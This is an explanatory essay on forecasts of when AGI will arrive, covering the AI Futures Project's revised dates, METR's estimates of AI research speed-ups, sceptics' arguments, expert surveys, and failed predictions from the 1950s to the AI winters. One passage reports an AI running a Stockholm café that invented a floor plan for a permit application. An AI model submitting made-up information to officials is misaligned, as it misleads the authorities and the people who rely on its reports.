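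Code output provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic production function, their total output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8x. This result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5x because AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and some of it nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Still, his figure covers all of a researcher's work, so Kokotajlo's 2x for coding alone doesn't look inflated.

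Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. The full model gives an earlier date because AI eventually takes over every coding task, so the gain doubles faster as that point approaches, and because AI also speeds up the research that produces its successors. He then moved his median one more month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

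### Four revisions in a year

| Update | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, similar answers |

The forecasts moved later in December mainly because the model and its settings changed, not because of events. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a programming error had also exaggerated AI's help during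 that period. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research, and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Revised settings, mostly for the time horizon, added the last year. Only about 0.6 years came from AI having progressed more slowly than the authors had expected.

Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The *Guardian* ran a headline about an expert who "delays timeline" for humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in the coverage. Some articles had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

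In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again, by about a year and a half. One reason was that new models had kept up the faster growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Another was that coding agents had become a large business, with Claude Code earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February.

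The August update changed less. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, although he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the inputs all came from one person with one general picture of AI progress. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his uplift settings.

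Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident.

The biggest change came on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had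 given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

For all progress to go 1.7 times as fast, staff must become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, which implies that staff would need to be about 2.6 times as productive.

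The November post estimated its dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The post also used the full model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027, but it moved later when the filter also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

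### As fast as is technically feasible

Before August, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's dates allowed for regulation or other interference. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but the group admitted that its authors hadn't thought much about it and that some had assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They considered this more informative than trying to estimate the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

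There is a good case for that choice, because a model of computing power and algorithms can't predict whether Congress will pass a law, and a single blended number would hide where each part of the forecast came from. But readers who want a date that accounts for a possible slowdown have to make the adjustment themselves, and it can change the answer. For example, if "likely" in the November forecast means 60%, a 25% risk of a slowdown that leaves only a 20% chance of reaching the milestone in time would lower the overall probability to 50%.

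The new condition also makes the forecasts harder to compare over time. If an author's April date included some allowance for slowdowns and his August date didn't, part of the shift between them comes from the change in the question. The forecast will also be hard to score, because if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and companies have held back, it will be neither right nor wrong. Taken literally, the August condition has already failed, since OpenAI has paused some of its training. The November wording is more practical because it excludes only substantial, deliberate slowdowns. But it no longer excludes a market crash or a war, which the model doesn't simulate.

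The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody acts to slow AI development, and the group is also trying to change that. It has published a plan for a managed slowdown and called for an industry-wide pause in its November post. Readers who quote "2027" without the assumption misrepresent a warning as a prediction that nobody will act.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa pointed out that changing just one of them, which sets how superexponential the time horizon's growth is, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had run a similar test in December. When he assumed exponential growth and kept his other settings, the date moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with the more recent doubling time of four months.

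A physicist who commented on the group's blog thought an infinite time horizon made no sense. He noted that chess programs are far better than any grandmaster but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. He thought an AI that could reliably do ten years of human work would already be superhuman, and that its horizon could keep growing exponentially after that.

Kokotajlo answered with a graph of two lines showing how much a person and an AI achieve as they spend longer on a task. The AI starts ahead but gains less from extra time, so the person eventually catches up, and the point where the lines cross is the AI's time horizon. Once the AI also gains more from extra time, the lines never cross. He conceded that real performance flattens out, and that an exponential curve with a lower requirement was also reasonable. Nothing observed so far settles the question, but the uplift method depends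 less on the answer.

Kwa responded to the complexity by building a model with eight parameters. It leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth, and AI never quite automates all research. People work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so by Amdahl's law, human labour is twice as productive when AI does 50% of the tasks and a hundred times as productive when it does 99%. With these deliberately cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. He took much of the model's structure from the AI Futures Model, so the two aren't independent. Still, his simpler model suggests that the forecast of "within ten years" is fairly robust, though the exact year depends on guesses.

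Another objection is that the time horizon measures performance on benchmarks, not real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. He got about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, while the original *AI 2027* curve was more than a hundred times higher. *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. Naam notes that a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, but he finds that the real-world figure is also growing much more slowly. That is a serious problem for dates based on the time horizon. The uplift method partly avoids it, because engineers report speed-ups in their actual jobs.

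### Large swings and a 4% surprise

After the December revision, one reader told the group that he trusted it somewhat less because of such a large shift, and asked for smaller predictions that people could check sooner. Someone with an 80% interval of more than 40 years should expect the median to move a lot when evidence arrives, so a large shift doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad. Even so, Lifland's change in November was extreme. In August he had given only a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would exist by June 2027.

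The AI Futures Project defended modelling under this much uncertainty in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to a pseudonymous critic. It compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armies learn from even though no real war will follow the script. It also recommended plans that don't backfire if the forecast is badly wrong. This is a good argument for building the model, but not for relying on a particular year.

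In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model gave a chance of under 4% that AI would provide a 1.7x speed-up by November. Either the model had badly underestimated how much AI helps with research, or the 1.7x figure is too high. The AI Futures Project mostly favored the first explanation. It tested several possible causes of the model's error without reaching firm conclusions, then used a filtered version of the same model as part of the new forecast. The filtering treats 1.7x as exact and discards more than 96% of the simulated futures, so the result is based on a small and unusual subset.

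The measurement is much less certain than that. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration at Anthropic between 1.3x and 3x. If it was 1.3x, the low end of that range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be about 1.24x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

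Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's share could be well below 80%.

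The November forecast looks right in direction but too confident. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reaches a similar view, although he is as worried as the forecasters and thinks most people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and warns that small errors in measuring an acceleration cause large errors in the predicted date. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed development and nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028.

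## The case for longer timelines

Before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30 years, if it came this century at all. According to Forethought, the policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that many people in that camp now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. They still disagree with the shorter timelines of Amodei and the AI Futures Project, for several reasons. AI may lack abilities that nobody yet knows how to build, or it may be worse at real work than its test scores suggest, and either would delay AGI. Companies and governments may also take decades to adopt AI, which would delay its economic effects even if AGI came early.

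### Who has moved

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who now works at Google DeepMind, has shortened his timelines considerably. In 2023, in *AI Timelines*, Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo each estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Erdil's median was 40 years, Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's four. Erdil later cut his to 30 years, largely because AI revenue had grown faster than he expected. His median then moved to 2045 and, in November 2026, to 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had planned a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but they agreed on more than he expected. Erdil now sees a chance of about 20% that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

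In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, predicted a "decade of agents". By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you could hire, according to Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Karpathy called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). Coding agents then improved enough that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He still compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer, who builds on unchecked assumptions and writes 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He has changed his mind about coding agents, but that doesn't mean he has abandoned his ten-year forecast.

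The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have hardly changed their view. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* still defended this framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). That large exception makes their forecast conditional too, because it holds only if the event the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 doesn't happen.

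Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also have not changed their views. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system, and in November he was still citing self-driving cars as proof of what AI can't do. Marcus expects no AGI this decade.

However, forecasters who publish precise dates have recently revised them only towards earlier ones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about 15 forecasts by well-known researchers and organisations. Most of those who revised their dates during 2025 chose later ones, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

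### Abilities that AI may lack

Erdil's case starts from AI's uneven progress. Models got good at mathematics and code quickly, but more slowly at agency (pursuing a goal over many steps), common sense and routine physical tasks, as *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* recounts. He suspects that some of these everyday skills look easy to us but are very complex products of evolution. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. Narayanan, who also argues for longer timelines, called the paradox "neither true nor useful" in January 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*.

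In late 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could learn continually, as a new employee does. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and within weeks programmers were handing whole projects to it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he knows of no progress on continual learning in between. He credits more data and computing power with making failure at each step rare enough for AI to complete long tasks.

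A little arithmetic shows why that could look so sudden. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% per step, the agent finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The same formula also favours the sceptics, because replacing staff takes much higher reliability than helping them. To finish 1,000 steps 99% of the time, the agent could fail at only about one step in 100,000. (Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, which makes the requirement less severe.)

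Reliability seems to improve with scale, while continual learning remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks people needn't solve it. He expects AI to automate AI research, probably in 2027, and thinks weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of training data will then "melt away". Erdil gives only a 10–20% chance over the next three years of a software-only singularity, in which AI could improve itself this dramatically with a fixed stock of chips. Much of their dispute over missing abilities is therefore about how likely such a singularity is.

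LeCun goes further and wants to replace the whole approach. According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*, he proposes systems that learn an internal model of the world and predict outcomes in an abstract form, not word by word. The newsletter adds that his alternative is years behind language models in practical use. He holds that language models complete patterns without understanding them, a view that has become hard to maintain in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model, which had no special training in mathematics, worked through the possible ways of disproving the conjecture and used a technique from a distant branch of the field.

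In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, and he wasn't sure what to make of it. He wanted to see a flash of insight of the kind people occasionally have. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November answers the first complaint. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

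Mathematics is still a poor test of judgement, because a computer can often check a proof, while a chief executive may not learn for years whether a decision was good. Amodei is almost sure that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Wiblin considers this question one of the main unresolved disputes in forecasting and says outsiders know very little about it.

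### Good test results, poor shopkeeping

AI's high scores on well-defined tasks may not mean that it can do most office work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's in fewer than 5% of cases, although by then the graders were AI. But in April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%.

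Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that tests of a model don't tell you whether a product built on it is useful. Part of the reason is that test designers specify the task, while in a real job half the work is finding out what the task is. Wiblin collected several attempts to measure the difference:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, models start with $500 and run a vending machine. They now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.
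- Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them. After two months the bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.
- AA-Briefcase simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. The best model did everything a task required about 3% of the time.

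The Stockholm café is weak evidence, since most new cafés run by people fail too. The results are still consistent with one another, and they concern capability, because an AI that can't set its own priorities isn't AGI under any of the stricter definitions. Some short-timeline forecasters agree about the next few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expect models to score so highly on existing benchmarks that the benchmarks will be nearly useless by 2028, and expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrives first.

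METR's time horizons may also overstate AI's abilities because METR times people who are new to each codebase. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the codebase well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, it would delay a forecast based on time horizons by only about 13 months.

AI can now do very large software tasks, which is an argument against longer timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But these tasks were easy to verify and needed little original thinking. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

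Models are also getting better at messy work, and another tenfold gain on Vending-Bench would take them past the human score. Nobody has managed to measure whether they are improving faster or slower on messy work than on tidy tasks. If they are only a few years behind on messy work, that delays AGI by the same few years. But if they are improving more slowly on it, the gap will keep growing and Erdil's forecast of 2040 becomes quite plausible.

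### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new technology has its impact through four stages, and that better AI models speed up only some of them. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and finally organisations change how they work to take advantage of them. Because each stage has its own delays, Narayanan expects the large effects of AI to take "decades, not months or years", as he told Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

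Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, so they expect it to be transformative, but slowly. One could accept both Amodei's date for powerful AI and most of their argument. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that Narayanan describes a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and argues that a system that good would be close to AGI, however normal its effects.

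Karpathy's description of adoption in October 2026 supports the case for longer timelines. By his estimate, about 6 billion people have barely used a language model, and some 20 million use the best ones professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. A small group can do in weeks what used to take experts years, while most professionals see only a modest gain, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

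In the first half of 2026, however, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised 700%, from a base already in the tens of billions of dollars. Wiblin doubts that any industry of this size has ever grown faster. This spending suggests that customers find AI useful, even if most firms have yet to reorganise around it.

Adoption is hardly a barrier for one kind of work, which is AI companies' own research. A company that wants to automate its research can use its own models immediately, without having to persuade hospitals, courts or banks. Narayanan therefore has to make an exception for recursive self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but believes that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

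Slow adoption could delay capability too, if AI can learn some jobs only by doing them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the question of whether developers can build AGI "in an ivory tower". If they can't, hospitals that refuse to let AI treat patients also keep it from getting the experience it needs to become a good doctor. Amodei is betting that broad training will make such experience largely unnecessary.

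Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the two sides disagree mainly about how technology changes over the long run, and only secondarily about AI itself. If so, leading AI researchers have no special authority on how quickly AI will be adopted or how much to trust comparisons with electricity, and an economic historian may be a better guide.

### What surveys and forecasting platforms predict

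The broadest survey is the one Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 among researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. It had 2,778 respondents, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The respondents' median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A median that moves 13 years in one year is a weak basis for planning, and this one predates both reasoning models and useful coding agents.

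In the more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. The second wave included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

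Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then for the date, assuming that happened, rather than asking directly when the system would exist.

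The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Headlines will quote 2050, but that date leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees. The overall chance by a given year is

P(AGI by year y) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year y, if before 2100)

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only around 2057. (The calculation is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers.)

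In February 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus's AGI question, which has nearly 2,000 responses, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. To count as AGI on that question, a single system has to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, score highly on a wide range of exam questions and solve programming problems.

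| Source | Respondents | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Same survey | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047 if before 2100 |
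| Metaculus, February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 responses | One system meets four conditions | 2033 |

Much of the spread comes from the word "every". If AI has to master every occupation, the date depends on the hardest one, and respondents can answer 2080 because of a single job that is hard to automate. Four fixed conditions leave no room for such exceptions. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so Wesney (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, that most debates about AGI timelines are about definitions, not technology.

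Survey forecasts depend on how the question is phrased, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for the year, and people don't answer the two consistently. Sarma and colleagues estimate that phrasing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

LEAP's wording is also a problem because it requires panelists to predict their colleagues' opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticised an earlier question of this type because the institute had reported the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario as the probability of that scenario. The AGI question is clearer, but its date still includes the time it takes to convince half the panel. If experts disagreed for years about whether AGI had arrived, the date would be later even though AI was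 no less capable.

The experts' other answers suggest that they expect more from AI than their 2050 forecast implies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the millennium" or greater, ranking at least with agriculture. That is well above the roughly 20% chance that the median expert gave for AGI by 2039. Some of them presumably think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. Their near-term expectations were also cautious. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model nearly reached the time horizon they had forecast for the end of 2026.

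### Broad timelines

Toby Ord argues, in a piece published by Forethought, that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is to spread probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick a side. Well-informed people from different fields look at much the same evidence and reach very different forecasts. Anyone confident of a narrow range has to believe, with little reason, that nearly all the others are wrong.

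Many of the experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Ord suggests mixing the distributions of several forecasters who disagree. For example, giving Erdil and Kokotajlo equal weight puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at a little over 35%.

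Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. That now looks low, because Erdil, one of the best-known advocates of long timelines, gives nearly the same chance for a more demanding milestone in barely two years. Equal weighting of short and long timelines also doesn't account for the fact that forecasters with long timelines have been shortening them. Anyone who expects this to continue should already have adjusted for it. Both points suggest shifting Ord's whole distribution earlier, though neither justifies a narrow forecast.

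When the distribution is broad, officials shouldn't plan around whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Officials also shouldn't wait for certainty, which will probably come too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

Ord wants governments to hedge by preparing more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least ready. But plans should also work in 2035, when the leading companies and the American president may be different and China may have a strong chip industry. A policy that relies on the goodwill of today's AI executives could be useless by then.

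Slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and if transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. To match a project that has its effect immediately, it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.8), or twice as valuable if the chance is 50%. Ord adds another reason to favour quick projects: AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, so each person's work counts for more.

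## Predictions before 2023 and the AI winters

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2028 or 2040, but many older AI forecasts have passed their dates. Sceptics cite them because researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and none have arrived. How much these failures count against today's forecasts depends on what the early researchers actually predicted and why they were wrong.

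### The famous predictions

Most of the well-known failures come from three founders of the field, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky.

| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Happened by 2026 at the latest |
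| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Did not happen |
| *Life* magazine, quoting Minsky, 1970 | "In from three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Did not happen |

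Simon and Newell made their predictions in a lecture that they published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. They also expected critics to find "considerable aesthetic value" in music written by computers, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Much of psychology consists of qualitative statements anyway. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

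The chess prediction came true 30 years late. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Today's forecasters also start with one skill, coding, because they expect AI that codes well to speed up AI research, which a chess program could not do.

Writers usually date Simon's twenty-year prediction to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would move the deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon probably did mean human-level AI. People can have a comparative advantage even if machines are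 better at everything, because it makes sense to use the machines where their lead is greatest. Simon also wrote in 1960 that "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" was much less than 25 years away, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

The *Life* quotation is the most embarrassing of the five and the least reliable. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls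 Alan Turing "Ronald". Critics of AI forecasters would do better to leave this quotation out and cite Minsky's undisputed prediction of 1967, which also failed.

The field as a whole was more cautious than its most famous members. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The last group, who expected it after 2022, were right, though the survey doesn't seem to have asked how sure they were. The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his date for very advanced AI by about 15 years between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994.

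### What failed first in the AI winters

An AI winter is a period when AI funding and confidence in the field both collapse. Popular histories list one in the 1970s and another beginning in the late 1980s.

In the 1970s, AI research ran into technical limits before it lost funding. Early programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With b choices at each step, there are bⁿ sequences of n steps, so ten choices over ten steps give ten billion. Researchers coped by having programs work in simplified worlds. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from 1971, could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table, but nobody managed to extend its techniques to language in general. American funders had already given up on machine translation after a damning report by a scientific panel in 1966.

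Britain cut its AI funding next. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. He presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's impressions after two months of reading and discussion. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Communications of the ACM, the council wanted grounds for cutting off a single controversial laboratory, in Edinburgh, and the report's effect abroad is unclear. In the United States, Congress barred the military research agency ARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military use. Congress acted out of Vietnam-era worries about the Pentagon's power over universities, not disappointment with AI.

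Many researchers hardly noticed a winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent society. But membership measures interest rather than progress, and the decade looks mostly like a technical plateau. One historian whom Muehlhauser quotes thought intelligent machines seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s.

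The second winter followed a much larger boom. Companies in the 1980s built expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers drew up from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure customers' orders. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The American government also put money into AI because it feared a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers.

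However, the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Firms that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. Again the methods failed first, this time because they cost too much to run, and then the market collapsed. The military agency, by now called DARPA, dropped its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, when projects had disappointed and budgets were tight.

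At a 1984 conference, during the AI boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, autonomous vehicles had failed, start-ups had closed and researchers had renamed their projects to get funding. He called it unlikely, but by the end of the decade it was well under way.

The slump lasted about two decades, until deep learning brought AI back to prominence in the 2010s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, from 1995 to 2010. Capabilities started growing again much earlier, if they ever stopped. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the middle of the slump, and researchers continued to work on neural networks under names such as "pattern recognition". A fall in funding can therefore harm the field's reputation more than its progress.

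The second winter is also weak evidence against forecasts of AGI, because the boom before it was about commercial software. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet error

Anecdotes can't show how typical these failures were. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one date for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range and the median of a group of experts' forecasts. If someone had forecast only a somewhat weaker AI or a superhuman one, he used that date unchanged.

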